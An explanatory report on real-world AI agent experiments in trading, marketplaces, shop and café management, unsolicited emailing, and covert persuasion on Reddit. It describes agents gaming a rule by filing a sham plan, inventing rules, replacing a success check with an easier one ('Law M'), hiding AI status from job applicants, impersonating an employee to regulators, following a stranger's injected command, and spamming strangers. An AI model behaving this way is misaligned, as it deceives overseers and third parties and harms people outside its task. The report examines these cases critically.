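Most agents lost some of their money, although the contests were too short to show whether any model could trade well. The six models in Alpha Arena started with a total of $60,000 in October 2025 and had $42,298 left 17 days later. Agents that haggled over second-hand goods for Anthropic's staff did better, and that experiment also provides stronger evidence about cause and effect, because Anthropic assigned the models at random.

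### Alpha Arena

Nof1 gave all six models the same instructions and told them to make as much profit as possible. The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. A perpetual future is a bet with no end date on an asset's price. Traders usually make it with leverage, taking a position several times as large as the money they put up. Nof1 allowed leverage because it speeds up results and tests how well a model manages risk.

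Jay A. Zhang, Nof1's founder, shared the final balances, which ForkLog published. Nof1 reported the habits in the last column, which it observed mainly in trial runs.

| Model | Final balance | Change | Trading habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% | Largest positions, highest stated confidence |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% | Set its exit prices far from the purchase price |
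| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% | Rarely bet on a falling price |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% | Traded most often |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% | Usually traded least, held positions longest |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% | Lowest stated confidence |

The true results may have been slightly worse. ForkLog notes that the contest's website showed lower figures, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%.

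Leverage makes results like these very hard to interpret, because it multiplies every price movement:

gain or loss on the stake = leverage × change in price

At tenfold leverage, a $1,000 stake controls a $10,000 position. A 10% rise in the price doubles the stake, and a 10% fall wipes it out, though in practice the exchange closes the position slightly before that point. A trader who correctly predicts next month's price can still lose the whole stake if the price falls for a single afternoon before then.

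On 19 October, for example, Claude used twentyfold leverage to buy 0.62 Bitcoin at a price of $108,026, a position of about $67,000 in an account worth $10,259. Less than 16 hours later, Bitcoin had risen 2.8% to the price at which Claude had planned to sell. The trade made about $1,840, or 18% of the account. A fall of 1.5% would have triggered an automatic sale and cost Claude about $1,030.

In between, the scaffold prompted Claude for a decision 443 times, and Claude kept the position every time, so the 443 decisions amounted to one bet. A contest can therefore produce thousands of decisions but few bets, and even those overlap because cryptocurrencies tend to rise and fall together.

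Around 27 October, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. The blog post *Zero alpha* (2025) compared this with a simulated trader that made random trades in the same coins with similar leverage. About one random run in ten did as well as the best model had done. If six such traders compete and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them does that well is:

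1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

A contest between six traders with no skill would produce a winner this good almost half the time. A week later, most of the gains had disappeared, and none of the final results looked better than random trading.

The losses don't prove much either. Qwen3-Max took the largest positions, and the model that bets the most is likely to finish near the top or bottom regardless of skill. Nof1 itself warned that early successes might be luck and that one short season could not show which model was best.

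Nof1's trial runs are more informative because the company could repeat them and change the prompt. Several models misread price data listed from newest to oldest, even when the prompt explained the order, and reversing the list fixed this. In another trial, Nof1 banned more than three "hold" decisions in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in its chain of thought that it couldn't hold a fourth time. It then filed a new trading plan, gave a neutral reason, and went back to holding.

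The next round, season 1.5, began on 19 November 2025. According to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025), eight models traded US stocks in four parallel contests, with $320,000 at stake. In one contest they had news and a memory, and in another they had to use high leverage on every trade. Aigazine reports that a "mystery model", Grok 4.20, won with a return of about 12% and that most of the others lost money. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek, the only models to make a profit in the first season, each had just under $6,000 left shortly after season 1.5 ended. The market and the rules had changed, but we would also expect this result if the first ranking had been mostly luck.

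A Chinese review from late November 2026, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), counts two seasons in total, presumably these two.

### A tournament with users' money

Alpha Arena put the organiser's money at risk. In early 2026, the company DX Research Group ran DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day tournament in which 3,505 people put up their own ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, for agents to trade. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's results.

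The agents all ran on the same Qwen model and traded 12 memecoins, joke cryptocurrencies launched for the event. Every few minutes, each agent had to choose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Owners could write instructions and set five sliders, such as one for how often to trade, but they could not choose individual trades. They could also pause their agent and withdraw any unspent ether.

According to Barton and colleagues, participants knew that the event was experimental, that they could lose real money and that their settings and trades were public. The company, DXRG, promised "blockchain Darwinism" in its launch announcement. The rules regularly eliminated the smallest coin and compensated its holders in the leading one.

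Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so a coin had to rise by about 4.8% before an owner could break even on buying and selling it. On roughly $20 million of trades, the fees come to about $460,000. Barton and colleagues compared groups of active owners, and in every group most people did not end with a profit. The most successful group was the 87 people who used the sliders and written strategies but never the chat, and only 41% of them ended with a profit. The paper's headline figure of 99.9% success is the share of valid trades that went through, not the share that made money.

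The causal findings come from before the launch, when the company replayed 3,000 market situations with different prompts. In one test, it changed only the position of the sentence about the 2.3% fee, moving it from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of the agents' reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. Agents had also justified 57% of their sales with invented rules, such as "Rule A". This fell to 3% after the company banned made-up rules and told the agents that their earlier decisions were not precedents. It's less clear which change mattered here, because the company made several changes to the prompt.

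These tests measured what agents did but didn't measure whether their owners benefited. In one test group, for instance, a better explanation of the eliminations helped raise the share of money that agents invested from 42.9% to 78.0%. The company counted this as an improvement, but investing less may have been better in a market with such high fees, where most active owners didn't make a profit.

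The tournament's findings are observational. On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought a coin called FEET within an hour. The agents could not communicate, but they saw the same market data, and each purchase made FEET look more popular to the next agent. Their shared model and prompt probably made the rush worse, though the tournament had no comparison group using different models.

Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold the same coin within ten minutes. Some of these were probably just busy periods. The agents made about 300,000 transactions, or around 100 every ten minutes. If half were sales, each coin would average about four sales every ten minutes with 12 coins left, and about eight with six left.

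Owners who gave specific instructions, such as when to sell, made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agent to pick winners. But the owners chose their own instructions, and people who write precise rules may know more about trading.

### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace in which Claude bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated on Slack without asking its owner for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

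Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the market, in which the agents agreed on deals that nobody carried out. In two of these, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Because the models were assigned at random, this is the best evidence from any of these experiments that a stronger model gets its owner more money. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, on an average price of about $20. The same buyer agreed to pay $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

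People didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker model, Haiku. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, a split at least that favourable to Opus would occur about 17% of the time. But a sample of 28 could easily miss a modest preference, so this is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. Nobody lost money by having the weaker model, because everyone had Opus in the real market.

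Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or the chance of a sale. The agents' main weakness was that they knew little about the employees they represented. One agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another employee told Claude to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls.

### Agents that had to earn their keep

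OpenLife, a project by researchers in Japan, gave six agents a reason to look for money themselves by making them pay their own running costs. An agent that ran out of money would stop. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) report on the first twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, in *OpenLife*.

None of the agents earned enough to replace the fixed starting balance of $600, so from 9 May the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day to keep them running. On day 85 a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's allowance, for a book of essays by an agent called sami. This was the first money any of the agents had earned.

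The researchers had also removed a standard instruction that told agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. Agents started more activity on their own afterwards, but the researchers had changed other parts of the system too and acknowledge that they can't separate the effects. They did not see agents try to escape their control or seize resources, though people were monitoring the agents and could stop them at any time.

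Strangers could easily influence the agents. An agent called liv received an unsolicited email containing an API key, a code that gives a program access to an online service, and ran a command with the key before checking who had sent the email. Another agent, Sami, built a small computer game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for one. Neither incident did serious damage, and the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact. One agent also exposed a fraudulent job marketplace, and the agents warned each other about it.

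Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an agent would need in order to support itself. Its expected income must at least cover its costs:

E[R] ≥ C

R is revenue, and C includes the model, online tools, computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, or roughly ten cents a post. But revenue alone doesn't show that an agent can cover its costs, and they point out that no comprehensive benchmark measured both income and costs.

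### Does cryptocurrency create new kinds of harm?

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argues that agents with cryptocurrency can do harm that is much harder to undo than mistakes with ordinary money. The Wall Street Journal's newsroom could return the PlayStation that Claudius had bought, and a bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong account. But no bank or government runs a cryptocurrency network, so usually nobody can block or reverse a payment. Accounts are not tied to names, which makes it hard to find out who took the money, or whether it was a person at all. An agent can also publish a smart contract, a program that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out automatically, and in most cases nobody can delete it.

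Some agents made expensive mistakes. One called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone about $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 in ether to an attacker who had slipped it a command.

Marino and Juels accept that there are exceptions. The issuers of some stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track a currency such as the dollar, can freeze them. Exchanges can identify customers who convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and Ethereum has had at least one rollback. Critics could say that these are familiar cryptocurrency problems with an agent in place of a person. Marino and Juels reply that agents make their own kinds of errors and can act on a much larger scale than people.

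The trading contests give their argument little support. Alpha Arena's models lost money on bad bets, which a stockbroker wouldn't reverse either, and most also lost money when they switched to stocks. In DX Terminal Pro, the agents could swap coins but not withdraw them, so a stranger could not have persuaded one to send away its owner's ether.

OpenLife fits the argument better. An agent that uses a stranger's API key before checking the sender might also pay a stranger's invoice, and a cryptocurrency payment would probably be unrecoverable. The rush into FEET suggests that thousands of agents with the same model and prompt might fall for the same trick. The danger is much greater when an agent can send money to anyone than when it can only trade.

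Less evidence supports the fear that agents will use cryptocurrency to keep themselves running when people want to stop them. Such an agent would need an income. OpenLife's agents had barely any, and the newer models in Andon Labs' business contest made no profit. A harmful smart contract is a more immediate concern, because it can keep taking people's money after the agent that published it has run out of money.

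## What happened when agents employed people?

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved from refrigerators in offices to businesses open to the public, and let agents hire and manage the staff. Neither its San Francisco shop nor its Stockholm café had made a profit by the latest reports. Luna, the agent running the shop, was a lenient and forgetful manager. It recommended dismissing an employee after Andon Labs prompted it to consider a dismissal, but news outlets incorrectly reported in August that Luna had fired the employee itself.

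### What Luna controlled at Andon Market

In 2025 Claudius offered somebody a job at $10 an hour, though it had no authority to hire. Luna had that authority, along with a shop, a credit card and $100,000. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that it also had email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. It stocked candles, prints, games and books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about the dangers of advanced AI.

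Andon Labs instructs Luna in its prompt to work proactively around the clock and make its own decisions, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Other agents work under Luna and share its access to the bank account and bookkeeping. Customers can talk to Luna through a telephone handset in the shop, while employees mostly use Slack.

Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, according to SFist (2026). By August, The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) listed the model as Claude Opus 4.8, though Stan still named Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs had probably switched models by then, as it did with Claudius, so Luna's mistakes in April may be weak evidence about the model that was managing staff in August.

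Luna decided not to use price tags, so that customers would have to phone it to ask what anything cost. The employees ignored this and labelled the goods, although Luna still set the prices. It charged $48 for Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, with the regular price of $25 still visible on the label underneath. By September, Luna still hadn't obtained a permit for the awning and the shop sign, which one employee thought a human manager would have done long before.

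### How it hired people, and what it told them

Luna posted job listings and interviewed applicants by phone, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Fortune reports two full-time employees. Pirate Wires (2026), which interviewed a part-time employee, counts three hires in total before the dismissal in August. Luna forgot to schedule anyone to work on opening day.

Luna confirmed that it was an AI only when applicants asked, according to Metodo Viral, which draws on Andon Labs' blog. Luna explained that mentioning this in a job listing would confuse candidates and probably scare them. But if the information would put people off, they needed it to decide whether to apply. It is unclear when applicants who didn't ask found out. Andon Labs could easily have prevented the problem by writing the first line of the job listing itself.

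The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. AI writes the database's summaries of news reports, and the OECD does not treat them as its official view.

Luna also watched its employees. After it saw one using a smartphone during a quiet period, it added stricter phone rules to the employee handbook, according to Moneywise. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, told NBC that this felt "dystopian". Many human managers have rules about phones, but few have time to watch security cameras all day. An agent could do that for every shift in every branch of a large chain. Luna was much less thorough, and it later failed to record most of one employee's late arrivals.

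### Sales at Andon Market

Andon Labs' founders said at the opening that they did not expect the shop to make much money. A visitor that month saw few customers and two employees who did not seem to be doing anything, according to iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF*. Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote on Andon Market's blog that revenue was growing and that it had started a book club, but acknowledged that novelty would bring people in only once.

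Schäfer gives the results after about four months, based on a report in the German magazine Der Spiegel. The shop had sold 800 products for about $25,000, while Andon Labs had paid Anthropic about $26,000 to run the model. Each product brought in about $31 and cost about $32.50 in AI use alone, before the cost of the product, rent and wages. Over a year, the AI bill would come to $78,000, which would probably pay for a human shop manager.

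Just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 remained. If the money from sales went back into the same account, the shop had spent:

$100,000 + $25,000 − $62,000 = $63,000

The $38,000 that has gone from the shop's budget seems too little to cover all its costs. Two full-time employees at $20 an hour would cost about $27,000 over 17 weeks. Together with the AI bill, that would leave only about $10,000 for stock, furnishings and four months' rent in an expensive part of San Francisco. Andon Labs may well be paying some of the bills separately, in which case the shop's real loss is larger.

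Luna had some success working with people nearby. Local artists and traders now sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop and hold craft evenings there, on terms they negotiate with Luna. Luna buys much of the remaining stock from Amazon, so customers could often order the same things from home.

### Did an AI fire someone?

According to TechFeed, Luna wrote the staff handbook six days before it hired the employee. The handbook called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The employee broke this rule, arriving late to 17 of 23 shifts. On one shift when they were working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. Luna recorded six of the late arrivals and said nothing about the other 11.

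By then Luna no longer had the handbook in its memory. Stan reports that Luna spent months giving the employee warnings and arranging extra training, without taking any contractual action. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) describes a snack run on the company card that Luna approved and then cancelled, but that the employee made anyway. Another time, Luna told the employee to "STOP" because they were about to leave the shop unattended.

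Andon Labs eventually intervened and told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, then to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal and advised that a person should deliver the news in conversation. Andon Labs employees reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Writing the attendance rule | Luna |
| Recording the lateness | Luna, for 6 of 17 late arrivals |
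| Raising the question of dismissal | Andon Labs |
| Recommending dismissal | Luna |
| Reviewing the recommendation | People at Andon Labs |
| Ending the employment | People at Andon Labs |

The claim that an AI fired someone is therefore misleading, though it has some basis. In many companies, a manager recommends a dismissal, the personnel department carries it out, and people say the manager fired the employee. But the manager would normally have raised the matter, whereas here Andon Labs raised it, with a question whose wording hinted at the answer. Barmann also had the impression that people had led Luna to the decision.

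Whether Luna's recommendation settled the matter depends on whether Andon Labs would have kept the employee if Luna had recommended it. If the company would have dismissed the employee anyway, Luna only supplied the reasons.

Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. This makes it less likely that Luna's answer was a fluke. But if the replays included the same leading question, they show only that strong models agree to a dismissal when someone suggests it. Andon Labs could learn more by giving the models the same records with a neutral question, and by asking the leading question about an employee who was nearly always on time.

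OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) records the dismissal in the incident database. Its full title adds that the firing led to financial losses, which gets the causes wrong. The shop had been losing money for months, and an employee leaving it closed during opening hours was more likely to cost it sales than the dismissal was.

Lukas Petersson concluded that a human boss would have acted much sooner, and that the case did not show an AI being more ruthless than a person. He also warned that developers are increasingly training models to be ruthless and follow goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. That forecast is about later models, and Luna's behaviour does not support it. The part-time employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called the job the easiest he had ever had and his manager "a damn near non-entity".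 He found the dismissed colleague unreliable and was more worried that Luna wasn't making any money.

Luna may not have learned much from the experience. To fill the vacancy, it quickly recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed their first interview.

### Mona's café in Stockholm

Andon Labs started the Stockholm café in a similar way, by signing a lease and sending it to Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, with a budget of $21,000. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), Mona turned the lease into a list of urgent tasks, such as registering a food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit on time.

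Within days Mona was advertising for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed. It rejected applicants who knew too little about speciality coffee, and hired two people. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, adds that Mona set up electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries, and got a permit for outdoor seating. This is a good record for work that is mostly forms and emails, with the serious exception that Mona pretended to be one of two employees in some of its emails to city regulators.

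The daily running of the café went worse. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a handful of staff. It ordered too much bread on some days and none on others, when the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off.

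Hanna Petersson, who works on the project at Andon Labs, blamed Mona's limited context window. Once an old order drops out of that window, Mona may place it again. This could well explain why Mona ordered from one supplier of disposables ten times in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. A list of stock and open orders, like the records Andon Labs had given Claudius, would probably prevent most of these duplicates.

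Mona made some of its strangest purchases because it didn't understand what people could do with the ingredients in the café's kitchen, not because it forgot earlier orders. Customers could see these purchases on a shelf that the baristas called the "Hall of Shame". *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on two of them. Mona bought 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches, to stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling.

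### Did business boom?

PYMNTS ran a headline about booming business three days after Landymore wrote that Mona was driving the café out of business. Both articles covered roughly the same period, and their figures are compatible.

PYMNTS reports that the café had revenue of 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659) in its first 14 days. Landymore, citing the Associated Press, reports sales of $5,700 since the café opened in mid-April. The Associated Press photographed the café on 5 May, 17 days after it opened. If its sales figure dates from that day, both reports imply about $335 a day.

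By the time of the Associated Press report, Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its budget, nearly three times the café's sales. Landymore blames needless supplies, while Andon Labs hoped the cause was one-off setup costs. The company's explanation is more plausible, since even thousands of napkins and gloves are fairly cheap. If the $13,000 deposit came out of Mona's budget, it would account for about four-fifths of the spending, and landlords normally return deposits at the end of a lease.

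The early revenue was also less impressive than it looks, because two deals brought in 27% of it. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes that other people could exchange for free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Mona deserves credit for negotiating both deals, but the café still had to make the 300 coffees. Excluding the deals, the café took in about $242 a day.

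Setup costs can't explain why the café was still unprofitable later. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Ten customers would have to spend about $24 each to match the $242 a day of the opening weeks, so sales have almost certainly fallen a long way. On many days, revenue was no higher than the cost of Mona's tokens, the pieces of text AI companies charge for. As in San Francisco, the cost of running the agent could leave nothing from the day's sales to pay staff.

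### Who is responsible for the workers?

Sherwood News writes that Andon Labs gave Luna "all responsibilities" of running the shop. The company couldn't give Luna legal responsibility, however, because an agent can't be a party to an employment contract or a defendant in court. As the legal employer, Andon Labs has promised the staff at Andon Market guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protections. Fortune quotes its statement that nobody's livelihood there "depends on an AI's judgment alone", to which the company added "For now."

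Andon Labs has to pay its employees even if Luna forgets the payroll or spends its whole budget. Ordinary employment law would require this even without the company's promise. The guarantee does not protect anyone's job, though. The dismissed employee lost their job after an agent's recommendation and a human review, which fits the company's statement because the agent did not decide alone. How much such a review protects an employee depends on the reviewers, who in this case worked for the company that had asked whether the employee was the right fit.

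The employees also depend on the agent for more than wages, since it sets their hours and rules, and its mistakes can make them lose a day off. Mona's emails to regulators are more serious, because an official with a question about one might well contact the barista whose name was on it. The barista would then need someone at Andon Labs who could explain what had happened and prevent a repeat.

Pay can raise the same problem. Barmann links to an April SFist headline saying that Luna was paying female employees less. With about three employees, a difference in pay could have many causes, and one shop is too little evidence to tell whether Luna tends to discriminate. But if an employee complained, Andon Labs would have to justify the difference, even if it had played no part in setting the wages.

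Andon Labs' protection for its workers doesn't fit well with its general view of safety. In its profile on Y Combinator's website, the company calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" and says it is building organisations that do without them. At Andon Market, however, human review is the main safeguard against an agent dismissing people by itself. The phrase "For now" suggests that the company sees this review as a stopgap until it has developed better controls, but it has not said what would replace the reviewers.

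### Are the shops just marketing?

Barmann writes that Andon Market has "no clear purpose for existing" except to market the start-up behind it, and admits that articles about it help the company. He also thinks it could be an early sign of what will happen at ordinary businesses.

The founders answer that they are studying situations they expect to become common. Axel Backlund told ABC News that they want to understand how models behave in these situations (Good Morning America, *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*). The founders also say they don't want to build a worldwide chain of AI-run shops, but that this future is coming regardless of what they do (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Hanna Petersson told the Associated Press that the café should reveal the ethical questions that come up when an AI employs people (interview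 carried by Daily Sabah).

The poor sales don't show that publicity wasn't a motive, because a shop can lose money and still be cheap advertising. Although the founders rule out a retail chain, Andon Labs has a commercial reason to attract attention. However, it publishes the shop's finances, prompts and models on its website, and shows the finances on a screen in the shop. A company that only wanted publicity would probably not disclose that its AI manager costs more than its customers spend.

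Still, the wish for attention seems to have affected how Andon Labs described the dismissal. It acknowledged in its blog post that Luna had "needed a nudge", but on Twitter, where many more people were likely to see the news, it announced that an AI boss had fired a human employee.

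## Who was affected without having agreed to take part?

The people affected were mostly strangers who received messages from agents. In Christmas week 2025, agents in the AI Village sent unsolicited thank-you emails to programmers, AI researchers and small organisations, and the programmer Rob Pike responded furiously. Others affected included suppliers, website moderators and the Stockholm police. Most of them probably lost very little time, but nobody can say how much, because the organisers recorded their agents' actions in far more detail than the effects on other people.

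### The Christmas emails

On 22 December 2025 the Village's organisers asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the organisers wanted the acts to reach a variety of people, and an act counted only if the agent got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it. Email was the easiest way to reach many people quickly, though the organisers did not tell the agents to email strangers.

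On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 emails to programmers who maintain free software, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thanking people in the AI community. The agents soon replaced the organisers' test with an easier one, which they called "Law M". They checked that Gmail had displayed a "Message sent" notice and that the email was in the Sent folder. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts, but AI Digest mentions only one confirmed positive response, a warm reply from someone who runs a chair-caning business. Their score under the organisers' rule was therefore much lower.

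*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) uses the data behind the Village's public replay page to reconstruct how the email reached Pike, who co-created the programming language Go and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the internet. Opus 4.5 found his address in the public records of Go's code. Adding ".patch" to the web address of a saved change on GitHub shows the email address of whoever made it.

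Opus 4.5 logged this discovery at 18:37 UTC and sent the email six minutes later. It needed four sessions on its computer because it kept ending them before it had finished the message. That morning it had already written to Anders Hejlsberg, who designed the programming language C#, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python. It was writing to about one famous programmer every 15 minutes, and after this third email it started looking for a fourth person to contact.

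In the email, Opus 4.5 thanked Pike for showing that "the best solutions often come from removing complexity". Pike posted an obscene reply on the social network Bluesky and added that he couldn't remember the last time he had been this angry. Much of his anger was about AI in general. He attacked the AI industry for its spending and its damage to the planet. According to *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment*, he also complained that companies had trained AI on his work without credit or payment.

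Two other programmers complained directly. Dan Abramov told Opus 4.5 that spamming people was not a kindness and asked it to confirm that it had raised this with the rest of the Village. Van Rossum wrote "Stop." Both replies come from a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that has at least one doubtful detail. It puts the complaints at 18:10 UTC on Christmas Day, but Opus 4.5 logged its email to van Rossum at 18:28. The summary's time must be wrong unless another agent had written to him earlier.

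At least one recipient seemed more puzzled than annoyed. A staff member at an open-education organisation wrote on OEG Connect that GPT-5.2 had emailed to thank them for their work, and that they found it odd for a language model to write as "I" and sign off "Warmly". GPT-5.2 had also written that no reply was needed, which was considerate but made the organisers less likely to get the confirmation they had asked for.

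### Should a person decide whom to contact?

The Village's organisers had already written about the false claims in their agents' emails to charities that autumn. Willison argued that agents will obviously make mistakes and that the organisers had missed the real problem, which was letting agents email strangers without any human review. He thought that contacting a stranger and taking up some of their day "needs to remain a uniquely human decision".

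Adam Binksmith, the Village's co-creator, replied on Twitter that the emails had probably wasted very little time. He said the agents needed email accounts because the organisers wanted to see how well they could do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. But he conceded that during the poverty goal, two months earlier, the organisers should probably have told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. They introduced that rule on 26 December. In another part of the reply, which Hawking quotes in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Binksmith called it "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals.

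Binksmith is probably right about the time. If 300 people each spent a minute on an email, they lost five hours between them. But the sender's effort no longer limits the number of emails. Somebody who writes a thank-you letter usually spends longer on it than the recipient does, so few people write hundreds. An agent can send them all week without taking up anyone's time but the recipients'. If a thousand organisations ran the same experiment, recipients would lose 5,000 hours a week.

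Binksmith also said that the agents had not emailed many people until recently. This is true of the emails that arrived. In the autumn, the Claude agents had mostly written to addresses they had made up. By December, Opus 4.5 could find real ones, and this small improvement in ability turned a mostly harmless habit into a nuisance.

Human review might not have stopped the email to Pike, though. Binksmith admitted that people had reacted more negatively than the organisers would have predicted, so an organiser who read the draft on Christmas morning could easily have thought it was nice and approved it. Even afterwards, commenters on the discussion site Hacker News disagreed about it. One, benatkin, called it "a nice enough email", and another answered that legitimate research would not affect people directly without their consent. Review would at least have reduced the number of emails sent,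 since no organiser would want to read hundreds of thank-you notes.

In May 2026 Willison made the same criticism of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. Its agent, Mona, had applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back for revision. Mona also repeatedly emailed suppliers with the subject "EMERGENCY" when it needed to correct its own orders. Willison considered this much worse than an unwanted thank-you note. The criticism is stronger in the case of the police, because a public authority has to process every application, while suppliers can charge a difficult customer more or drop it.

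### Who sent the email?

The sender's name on the email to Pike was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model". The agent signed it with the model's name, followed by "AI Village" and a web address. A notice below the signature stated that the recipient was dealing with an AI system and that all conversations with it would be public by default.

The email disclosed what had written it but did little to show who was responsible. The text didn't mention Sage, the charity that runs the Village. The best-known name in it was Claude, and Willison saw several comments from people who were outraged that Anthropic would send such emails, though Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. On Hacker News, one reader asked others to spend 30 seconds on the Village's website before claiming that Anthropic had sent the email.

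The confusion did some harm to Anthropic's reputation and was also a problem for the recipients. Anyone who wanted the emails to stop needed to reach a person who could stop them, but Abramov and van Rossum sent their complaints to the agent. A line in each email with Sage's name and an organiser's address would have fixed this.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Another experiment had caused a much bigger scandal eight months before the Christmas emails. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a forum on Reddit, told its users that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly been testing AI on them. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind.

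According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments between November 2024 and March 2025. They counted the deltas, which users award when a comment changes their view. They used 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

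The researchers also had a model guess users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories, so that the comments could appeal to them personally. In the prompt for this step, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

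The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments, but argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. The moderators answered that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. A downloaded copy can't show whether a new comment would have changed the original poster's mind, but the researchers could have recruited volunteers who agreed to debate online without knowing which of their opponents were AI.

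The study may not have had much value anyway. The researchers found that their AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters. But Willison, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, pointed out that the researchers had let the model invent a persona and past experiences. The result could just mean that making up a moving life story wins more arguments than sticking to the truth.

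The researchers said that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. According to the university's account, reported by 404 Media, the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. In a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal, the moderators said that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without asking it again.

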